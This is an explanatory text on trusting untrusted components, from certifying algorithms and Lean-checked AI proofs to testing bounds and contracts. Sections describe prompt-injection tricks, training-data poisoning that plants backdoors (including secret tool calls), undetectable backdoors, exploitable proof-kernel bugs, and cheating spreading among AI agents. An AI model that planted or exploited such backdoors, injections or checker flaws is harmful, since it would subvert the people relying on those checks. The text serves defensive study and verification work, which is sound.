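A certifying algorithm returns each answer with a witness, which is evidence that makes the answer easy to verify. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes a scheme in which a program receives an input x and returns an answer y and a witness w. A separate checker reads all three and accepts y only if w proves that y is correct for x.

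*A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) illustrates this with the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides two others exactly. For 252 and 198, the program returns 18 together with the numbers 4 and −5. The checker confirms that 18 divides both inputs and that

4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18

Any common divisor of 252 and 198 must also divide the left side, and therefore 18, so none is larger than 18. A corrupted program might return 9, which also divides both inputs, but it could not supply a witness for 9, because every sum of multiples of 252 and 198 is a multiple of 18.

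A witness can also prove that something is impossible. Suppose a manager wants to split some employees into two teams with no rivals on the same team. The program returns either a valid split as the witness or, if none exists, a ring of an odd number of employees in which each is a rival of the next, such as three people who are all rivals of one another. Neighbors in the ring must be on different teams, so the teams would have to alternate around it, which is impossible with an odd number of people. The manager can check this without knowing why every impossible case contains such a ring or how the program found it.

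Mehlhorn and Näher made checking results a design principle for LEDA, a software library, after they found a bug in one of its programs. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) dates the change to around 1995. McConnell and colleagues know of more than 100 certifying algorithms, including ones for most problems in an introductory course. Mehlhorn's lecture slides, *Certifying Algorithms*, point out that a supplier can even keep the program secret and publish only the checker.

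Ordinary testing covers only inputs for which the developer already knows the right answer, so it can easily miss a backdoor. A checker examines every output the program produces in use, including any that a trigger causes. It also avoids the Busy Beaver problem, because nobody has to predict what the program will do later. McConnell and colleagues were concerned with bugs, but the guarantee holds whatever causes a wrong answer, so it also covers deliberate attacks.

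The checker needs its own copy of the input, since a corrupted program could otherwise alter the input and return a correct answer for the altered version. A program that never returns a valid witness cannot get a wrong answer accepted, but it can prevent the system from getting any answer.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

In mathematics, the witness can be a proof written in enough detail for a program to check every step. Lean, a programming language for writing such proofs, is built around "a small trusted kernel checking untrusted proof terms" (Freer and Subramanian, 2026, *Lean*). The kernel applies the rules of logic, and everything that helps write the proof, including any AI model, stays outside it.

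In September 2026, OpenAI used Lean to check its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The problem concerns the equations that describe how fluids move, and asks whether a motion that starts smoothly always stays smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it does not, because under a smooth outside force the fluid's speed can grow without limit in a finite time.

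OpenAI divided its AI agents into groups, assigning some to prove that the motion stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once and reached its proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Its agents exchanged many of the 2.7 million messages that went into solving the problem. GPT-6 Astra, a different model, then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

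Nobody could have vouched for all 10,000 agents, and many of them probably made mistakes or followed useless ideas. Cheating can also spread through a large team, as Vaid's experiments showed. These problems don't make the theorem less certain, because the kernel would have rejected an invalid step whoever wrote it. Unlike a majority vote, which needs most voters to be right, this method needed only one valid proof. Quanta Magazine reported that the check was a large part of why mathematicians were confident in the result.

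Checking a proof usually takes much less work than finding one, but it can still require a lot of computing power. One Lean checker verifies Mathlib, a mathematical library with 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that compiling it failed for lack of memory and succeeded only on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

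### What mathematicians still have to trust

#### The statement

The kernel checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person has to confirm that the statement means what it should. Xena Project gives a short piece of Lean code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 is a solution and the statement is false. This mistake does little harm because nobody can prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. For example, a theorem with a contradictory assumption is always true, and a corrupted agent could add such an assumption on purpose.

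In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, with Lean code for 290 of the theorems. According to Xena Project, the code for about 38 of these does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of a conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader could easily assume that Lean's kernel had checked the main result.

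Some statements are also very long. A formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem in algebra, relies on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, and the Xena Project's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. The Navier–Stokes result is easier to assess because OpenAI's notes on the code, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, match its two formal theorems to alternatives C and D in the Clay Institute's official description.

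It is safest for the user to write the theorem statement and let the untrusted component supply only the proof. Comparator, a tool from Lean's developers, supports this by checking a proof against a fixed target theorem (Rute, 2025, *Does anyone use Comparator?*).

A correct formal proof does not guarantee that the explanation people read is also correct. Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argues that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written proof. The theorem is proved either way, but mathematicians who want to rely on the written argument have to check it separately.

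#### The axioms and the kernel

A proof can depend on any assumption its author adds, so readers also need to see which axioms it uses. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a collection of formal statements, accepts a solution only if it uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones and leaves no step unproved. It also marks its versions of two problems as incomplete, so a proof of either would not count.

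The kernel can have bugs too. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance. The kernel accepted it because a bug made the kernel skip a necessary check on one kind of definition. According to Lean (2026), a malicious program could have used the bug to get any theorem accepted. Developers released a fix an hour after receiving the report.

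Lean users can recheck proofs with independent kernels, but a slightly outdated version of nanoda, the main independent kernel, also accepted the disproof. de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that nanoda had an unrelated bug, which its developers had fixed a week before the report about Lean. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda bug report.

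In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), a post on the blog Machine Logic, Lawrence Paulson was sceptical of this kind of redundancy. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that OpenAI had helped find several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them. Independent checkers therefore help, but an attacker who can search for bugs in both the kernel and the checker may still get past them.

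Lean's developers have since applied the principle to the checker itself. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a proof-checking kernel that Anthropic's Claude models wrote under close supervision. Claude also wrote a proof that con-leche is consistent, meaning that it never accepts a proof of a contradiction, and the official kernel checked that proof. Users therefore do not have to trust Claude's programming, but they still have to trust the official kernel on that one proof, the set theory the proof assumes, and the compiler and other software that run con-leche. To reduce this last risk, the developers made a second version in a different programming language.

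These precautions mainly guard against deliberate attacks. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports no case of an AI agent trying to exploit a bug in Lean without being told to. Breitner supervised the work on con-leche, which mathematicians used in November to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Careless descriptions may be more common than faulty kernels. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a check of 26 Lean files on the site. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on the site's pages overstated what the files proved.

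### A* search with a corrupted heuristic

A search can safely use an untrusted component if something else limits how much worse the search's answer can be than the best one. For example, a delivery planner might use A* to choose between two routes from a depot to a shop, one over a bridge and the other through a tunnel. The road from the depot to the bridge has a weight of 1, and the road from the bridge to the shop also has a weight of 1, for a total of 2. The road to the tunnel has a weight of 2, and the rest of that route has a weight of 3, for a total of 5.

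A* explores places in order of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the cost of reaching place n and h(n) is the heuristic's estimate of the remaining cost. With accurate estimates, the bridge scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the tunnel scores 2 + 3 = 5. A* explores the bridge first, reaches the shop and returns the route that costs 2.

If an attacker raises the estimate for the bridge from 1 to 10, the bridge scores 11, so A* explores the tunnel first and reaches the shop by a route that totals 5. With nothing left to travel, the shop's score is also 5. This is lower than the bridge's 11, so A* stops and returns the tunnel route. Its usual guarantee of finding the best route fails because the estimate for the bridge is too high.

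A separate lower bound exposes the error. Suppose the company's own price list shows that every road costs at least 1. The driver pays 1 to reach the bridge and needs at least one more road to get to the shop, so a route over the bridge costs at least 2. If U is the cost of the best route found so far and L is the lowest cost that any unexplored route could have, the planner's answer is at most

U / L = 5 / 2 = 2.5

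times as costly as the best route. The planner can be set to continue until this ratio falls to an acceptable level. Here it explores the bridge next, finds the route that costs 2 and has nothing left to explore, so it has proved that this route is the cheapest. If it has to stop early, it can still report that its answer may cost up to 2.5 times too much.

The corrupted heuristic still affects the order of the search, so it can waste a lot of time, but it can no longer make the planner present a bad route as the best. The lower bound must be correct but need not be precise. If the road from the bridge to the shop really cost 9, the bound would still be 2 and the planner would do some unnecessary work. The map and the prices are also part of the trusted core, because no bound will reveal a bridge that is missing from the map.

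Many optimization methods produce bounds like this themselves. Primal-dual algorithms, for example, build a solution and a matching bound together, and McConnell and colleagues note that every such algorithm is a certifying algorithm.

### Algorithms with untrusted predictions

A system often has to act on a forecast before anyone can check it, but it can limit the damage from a bad forecast by choosing how far to follow it. *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024; a corrected version of a 2018 conference paper) shows how, using a classic problem called ski rental.

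A skier can rent skis for $1 a day or buy them for $b, without knowing how many days the trip will last. The lowest possible cost, in dollars, is the smaller of b and the number of days. Without a forecast, the skier can rent for b − 1 days and buy on day b, which never costs more than twice that minimum. A skier who relies entirely on a forecast pays the minimum if the forecast is right, but if it wrongly predicts a short trip, the skier may keep renting with no limit on the cost.

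Kumar and colleagues use a number λ between 0 and 1 to control how much the skier trusts the forecast. If the forecast is for at least b days, the skier buys on day λb. Otherwise, the skier waits until day b/λ to buy. A lower λ means more trust, because the skier buys sooner after a long forecast and later after a short one.

The guarantees follow from a few cases, ignoring rounding. If a long forecast is right, the skier pays at most λb in rent and b for the skis, when the best possible cost is b. The ratio is

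(λb + b) / b = 1 + λ

If a short forecast is right, the skier only rents, which is the best choice. A wrong long forecast does the most harm when the trip ends just after the skier buys, on day λb. The best choice would have been to rent throughout, so the ratio is

(λb + b) / (λb) = 1 + 1/λ

A forecast that wrongly predicts a short trip does the most harm when the trip lasts until the skier buys on day b/λ. The skier has then paid b/λ + b instead of b, so the ratio is again 1 + 1/λ.

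The table shows these cases when skis cost $100 and λ is 0.5, so the skier buys on day 50 or day 200.

| Forecast | Actual trip | Skier pays | Best possible | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days or more | 100 days | $149 | $100 | 1.49 |
| 100 days or more | 50 days | $149 | $50 | 2.98 |
| Under 100 days | 50 days | $50 | $50 | 1.00 |
| Under 100 days | 200 days | $299 | $100 | 2.99 |

The skier therefore pays at most 1.5 times the best possible amount if the forecast is correct, and at most 3 times that amount whatever the forecast, even if an attacker chose it. The same calculation applies to a company deciding whether to rent or buy a server. The company needs a correct price and an accurate count of the days, but it does not have to trust the forecast.

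The price of this protection is a worse result when the forecast is right. According to *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025), later work proved that the trade-off is the best possible, in the sense that no fixed rule can improve one limit without worsening the other. If a forecast is wrong in the worst way with probability q and otherwise correct, the average of the two limits is lowest when

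λ = √(q / (1 − q))

for q up to 50%. A λ of 0.5 therefore suits someone who expects such a forecast a fifth of the time.

Choosing the purchase day at random does better on average. With the same prices and λ, the limits fall to about 1.27 and 2.6. But these limits apply only to the average cost, and they assume that the attacker cannot see the random choice before deciding how long the trip lasts. The 2018 paper claimed a slightly stronger limit for this method than was correct, and *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (Wei and Zhang, 2020) repeated the claim. A proof checker would have rejected the faulty proof of the original claim.

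### Where checking falls short

The results of many tasks are hard to check. To confirm that a summary of 500 emails leaves out nothing important, someone would have to read most of the emails. A learned critic could grade the summary instead, but critics can be badly wrong on inputs that someone has optimized, as the attacks on KataGo and on reward models showed. Facts about the outside world, such as a supplier's new bank details, are also hard to check without a reliable source.

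Other checks cover only part of the goal. Comparing each invoice with the company's own records would stop many attacks on the invoice assistant, but it would not show whether the goods had arrived. Tests for code also cover only some inputs and behaviours, so a program can pass them all and still send customers' data to a stranger. Researchers have likewise planted backdoors in models trained with verifiable rewards, even though the checks of mathematics and code were correct.

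A formal proof can cover every input. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) used AI to prove that cryptographic code written in Rust meets its specification, and the Lean kernel checked every proof. But the proofs are about a Lean translation of the code, so the translation tool must also be trusted. The specification may also leave something out. For example, code that always returns the right value could still reveal a secret key through its running time.

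Checking a result also does nothing about harm that a component causes while producing it. An agent with access to company files could send them to an attacker and then return a correct proof. OpenAI isolated and monitored its mathematical agents while they worked. Running the check can also be risky. The Xena Project's author put Anthropic's code in a sandbox before compiling it, because AI-written code could in theory delete files.

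The timing of a check matters for actions too. If a corrupted tool books the wrong flight, checking the airline's records will catch the mistake only after the traveller has a non-refundable ticket.

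## Vetting components before use

When nobody can undo a system's actions, a company has to judge the components before installing them. Some questions have firm answers, such as whether a file has changed since its supplier released it. Establishing that a component will behave well on every input is much harder.

### Hashes, signatures and inventories

SHA-256, a common hash function, computes a 256-bit hash of a file, and changing a single character in the file gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. If the developer of the invoice assistant records a model's hash after testing it, they can later confirm that the copy in use is identical to the one they tested.

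A digital signature also identifies the signer. The supplier creates it from the file and a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed this exact file.

A model with a backdoor would pass both signature and hash checks if its supplier had signed it, whether or not the supplier knew about the backdoor. These checks also miss tampering that happens before release. The attackers in the LiteLLM compromise published their versions with the project's own credentials, so anyone who compared a download with the hash on PyPI would have found a match.

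A component inventory is a record of what a system contains. A software bill of materials lists each library and its version, and an AI bill of materials adds the models and the sources of their training data. An inventory is most useful after someone discovers a problem in a component, because the company running the system can search for the affected version, even if it was installed as part of another package. But an inventory includes only what suppliers disclose, and a poisoned model would appear in it under its ordinary name.

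### The March 2026 guidance

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) recommends these checks in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning: Supply chain risks and mitigations*, which it revised in March 2026. Its partners on the guidance are the US National Security Agency (NSA) and agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea and the UK. CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, announced separate guidance on data in *New best practices guide securing AI data released* (2025).

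The March text covers data, models, software, hardware and outside services. It advises organisations to test outside data on isolated systems before using it, and to keep a registry of the model versions they have verified, tested and approved. It also recommends file formats that cannot execute code, because some model files can run hidden code when loaded. Research from 2025 found that security checks on popular sharing platforms missed such files.

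The agencies acknowledge limits to their advice. Hashes and signatures verify a file only against its source, so they do not reveal changes made before publication. Methods that record every change to a dataset since its creation are still in development. Developers can look for poisoning by comparing a model's results with reference data, but this is useless if an attacker has poisoned the reference data too. The guidance leaves each organisation to decide which measures to take and does not specify how much testing is enough.

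### What clean tests show

Suppose a component fails on a share p of inputs. The chance that it passes n independent random tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a perfect result is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

After n tests with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Claude Opus 5 with its safeguards had no failures in 129 browser scenarios, so the upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/129, or 2.3%. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would require about 30,000 tests with no failures.

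The bound holds only if testers draw their cases at random from the inputs the component will receive in use, but an adversary chooses inputs for the harm they do. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company builds in a backdoor that responds to tiny changes in an application, such as in the last digits of the amount, and sells those changes to applicants.

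Suppose one ordinary application in a billion would activate the backdoor by chance. If the bank tests 3,000 random applications, its chance of finding the backdoor is about three in a million. The bank can correctly conclude that the model fails on less than 0.1% of ordinary applications, even though the backdoor works for every applicant who pays.

Testers can include attacks among their cases, as Anthropic did in the browser scenarios. The bound then covers only attacks like the ones they tried, because nobody can randomly sample the attacks that future adversaries will invent. *AutoPI* (2026) cites a study of eight defences for agents in which adaptive attackers with full access to the model defeated each defence more than half the time.

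Repetition among the attacks further weakens the evidence. If 129 attacks were all versions of ten techniques, and each technique either worked or failed as a whole, the testers would in effect have run only ten trials. The exact bound for ten trials in which no attack worked is 26%.

### Duplicate attacks in training

Developers also train the agent on successful test attacks so that it learns to resist them. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the study behind Zorz's warning about repeated attacks, tested whether training on more of these attacks makes an agent more resistant.

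Two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, attacked small open models on 560 practice tasks. PISmith beat Qwen3 4B on 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer beat it on 33% and collected 4,282. He et al. trained one copy of Qwen3 4B on each collection, then tested both copies on 40 AgentDojo tasks, using three attack methods that had not appeared in training. The table shows how many tasks the most successful of the three methods hijacked.

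| Model | Training method | After RL-Hammer's attacks | After PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Qwen3 4B | Imitating correct actions | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Imitating correct actions | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |

PISmith's collection was larger for both models, but it left the agent easier to hijack in three of the four comparisons. Both collections probably still made the agents harder to hijack than they were before training. According to Zorz, the researchers chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded against the untrained Qwen3 4B on them.

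The result depends heavily on the first row. The two Llama collections differed in size by only 7%, and their results differed by one or two tasks. When Qwen3 4B learned by imitation, the larger collection gave slightly better results. The collections also came from different tools, so they differed in more than size. The study is good evidence that finding more attacks does not guarantee a stronger agent, but weak evidence that it usually produces a weaker one.

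He and colleagues think duplicates explain at least part of the gap. Both tools learn by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each success. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as claiming the user's task is already finished, it can keep earning the reward by repeating the trick on other tasks. Both tools also have an incentive to vary their attacks, but it measures differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that their tool met this incentive by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. An agent that trains on thousands of such attacks may learn to resist one trick but remain vulnerable to others.

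To test this explanation, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each attack redirected the agent, leaving out details such as account numbers. They reduced the descriptions to a set of basic techniques and scored, from 0 to 1, how well those techniques explained a separate group of attacks. If a tool kept finding useful techniques, its score should have risen throughout training. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 against Qwen3 4B, and PISmith's stopped improving early. A new tool trained with an extra reward for unfamiliar techniques reached about 0.60. A language model also assigned the scores, so they are only a rough measure of variety.

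Training on attacks can also make an agent less useful. Llama 3.1 8B completed 40% of ordinary tasks before training and about 16% after learning by imitation. A developer vetting an agent therefore needs to know how many distinct attack techniques it has faced and how much ordinary work it can still do.

### Poisoned model weights

A model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, are especially hard to inspect. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes tampering with the code that runs a model from poisoning its weights. Malware scanners can look for tampered code, but a poisoned model contains no malicious program, only a learned tendency to misbehave when a trigger appears.

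An attacker can poison a model's weights just by publishing documents that a developer later collects as training data. Researchers used to assume that this required a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which would make large models hard to attack. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set to teach the model to write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

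At every model size, 250 planted documents were enough, but 100 were not. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this did not protect them. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If the attack had required 0.1% of that text, the attacker would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

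Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later training that turns a model into an assistant. They planted a backdoor that made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. *SilentCall* (2026) reports that the number of poisoned examples also determines whether an attacker can plant backdoors that make agents secretly call tools. In that study, the user saw the same reply with or without the trigger.

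These results suggest caution about the percentages in earlier studies of poisoned preference data. Souly and colleagues point out that those studies did not vary the mix of clean and poisoned data. An attack that needed 5% of a small dataset might need a much smaller share of a large one.

The main experiment used a fairly harmless backdoor, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether it would survive realistic safety training. More training on clean data slowly weakened a similar backdoor that switched the model's language. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, so the experiments do not show that 250 documents would be enough to backdoor the largest commercial models.

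### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors are undetectable in practice, assuming certain standard cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe. One of their constructions works on any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The attacker secretly modifies the classifier to check the fine details of each input for a digital signature and change its decision if the signature is valid. A tester who can run the classifier but not look inside it would have to forge a signature to find even one input that reveals the backdoor.

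A stronger construction also defeats an inspector who has the weights and the training data. The attacker follows the normal training procedure but secretly chooses the random numbers that it starts from. For any efficient test D, the difference

|P(D flags the backdoored model) − P(D flags a clean model)|

is then too small to be useful. Unlike the Busy Beaver argument, this result applies to ordinary finite models and to inspectors who can read every weight. However, Goldwasser and colleagues proved it only for two simple kinds of model, one of them a neural network with a single hidden layer. The proof does not cover the much more complicated networks behind language models.

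One proposal is to check the training process instead of the finished model. A supplier could prove that it ran an agreed procedure correctly, with random numbers the customer provided. This works if the customer is paying only for computing power. It is much harder if the supplier also designs the procedure.

An attacker who can only contribute training examples has less power. Kaneko (2026) observes in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that the poisoned examples have to teach the model to recognise the trigger. A defender with as many examples, labelled by whether they contain the trigger, could run the same training to learn to recognise it. The attacker therefore can't use poisoning to plant a trigger that is too complicated for the defender to learn. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with Kaneko's proof.

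Kaneko's result helps only defenders who already have examples of the trigger, which may be very hard to find. But it means a dishonest supplier of finished weights has ways to hide a backdoor that are unavailable to someone who only plants documents.

### The state of backdoor detection

TrojAI, a research programme run by the US intelligence agency IARPA, spent several years looking for ways to detect backdoors in finished models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights, is fast but becomes less effective as models grow. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to search for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It was arguably more successful but needs much more computing power.

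Detectors often did well only on the kind of backdoor their developers had prepared for. In one test on language models, where triggers worked more than 95% of the time, the best detectors from four teams perfectly separated backdoored models from clean ones. When evaluators ran the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the worst result fell to roughly the level of random guessing. An unreliable backdoor can still be useful to an attacker who can try it many times.

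Detectors also flagged some clean models because they had learned accidental shortcuts that behaved like triggers. An attacker could exploit these shortcuts too, so such an alarm is not always a mistake. Reese and colleagues also report that nobody can reliably remove a backdoor without damaging the model or leaving part of the backdoor behind. They call large language models an unsolved security challenge.

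Microsoft announced a scanner for backdoors in language models in February 2026. Poisoned models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, so the scanner gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data, then searches them for phrases that change the model's internal activity in characteristic ways. The scanner does not need to be given the trigger in advance, and the search is easier because partial versions of a trigger often activate the backdoor.

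*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, the false alarm rate could still be as high as 21% (the exact 95% upper bound). The scanner also needs access to the weights, and Microsoft reports that it works best when the trigger always produces the same output, so a backdoor that made an agent write subtly insecure code would be harder to find.

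Another detection method can come close to a trigger without finding it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model whose trigger was a marker containing the word "deployment". The method first suggested phrases about deployment, which would give an inspector a useful clue, but none of them set off the backdoor.

Matsuoka adds that testing a model in a chat window cannot certify it for use in an agent. The trigger could be the name of a connected service or a particular set of permissions, neither of which appears in a chat. Harmful instructions can also enter the agent's memory after the model has passed every test. A company therefore has to vet the whole system, and vet it again whenever its tools or permissions change.

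### Assume-guarantee contracts

Engineers who build systems from many parts often write down what each part needs from the others. An assume-guarantee contract is a pair (A, G), in which the component guarantees G if assumption A holds. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that issues refunds. The contract assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisation and requires the agent to stay within the authorised limit. If the service supplies a false limit, the agent can stay within it and still pay out too much.

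Engineers can chain contracts when one component's promise satisfies the next one's assumption. For two components,

if A₁ ⇒ G₁, G₁ ⇒ A₂ and A₂ ⇒ G₂, then A₁ ⇒ G₂

The whole system's guarantee then depends only on the first assumption, and nobody has to test every combination of the components' behaviour. Contracts can also allow for errors. *ScenicProver* (2025), for example, calculates the probability that a system satisfies a contract. If three components each have at most a 1% chance of violating their contracts, the chance that at least one does is at most 3%, even if the failures are related.

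The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes contracts as a standard way to verify concurrent systems, but calls adapting them to language models an open challenge. A language model's failure rate is usually measured in tests, and an attacker who chooses the inputs can push the real rate far above the measured one.

#### A contract for a retriever

Suppose the invoice assistant looks up a supplier's bank account in a collection of documents. The retriever selects ten passages, a model reads each one separately, and software combines the answers by vote. The contracts might be as follows.

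| Component | Assumption | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever | The collection contains at most k corrupted passages | At most k of the ten selected passages are corrupted |
| Voting system | At most k of the ten passages are corrupted, and the correct account leads by more than k votes among the others | The system outputs the correct account |
| Payment tool | The account is correct | The money goes to the supplier |

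The retriever cannot return more corrupted passages than the collection contains, so its guarantee is trivially true. RobustRAG's certificate supports a guarantee like the voting system's, but only for questions on which the genuine passages agree strongly enough. Ordinary code can enforce the payment tool's guarantee. The first assumption, that the collection contains at most k corrupted passages, is hard to establish.

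To verify it by sampling, an auditor would have to rule out k + 1 or more corrupted passages. Suppose there are exactly k + 1, and the auditor reads a random share f of a large collection. The chance of missing all of them is about (1 − f)ᵏ⁺¹. To bring that down to 5%, the auditor needs

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/(k + 1))

To be 95% confident that a collection contains at most one corrupted text, an auditor would have to read a random 78% of it. That is about 2.1 million texts in a collection of 2.7 million, the size used in the PoisonedRAG experiments. If the auditor read only 3,000 random texts and found them all clean, the collection could still contain up to about 2,700 corrupted ones at the same confidence level. The PoisonedRAG attack needed only five for each question it targeted. The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every false passage, but to spot a false bank account number,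 for example, they would already have to know the correct one.

Even an audit of this size is impossible on the open web, because nobody has a complete list of pages to sample from. An attacker can also publish new pages as soon as the audit ends. Limiting the retriever to one passage per website does not help much either, because one person can set up many websites.

A company can do better with a private collection. It could let only approved suppliers add documents and have the retriever select at most one passage from each supplier. If no more than k suppliers are dishonest or hacked, and the access controls work, at most k of the selected passages will be corrupted. The company still cannot prove that its suppliers are honest, but it can make a reasonable judgement about a short list of firms it already deals with.

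That judgement no longer applies if someone later connects the collection to incoming email. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) notes that a chain of contracts helps engineers assess such changes, because they can trace which promises relied on the old condition. Here, the change would invalidate the retriever's promise, and with it the assurance that the payment goes to the right account.
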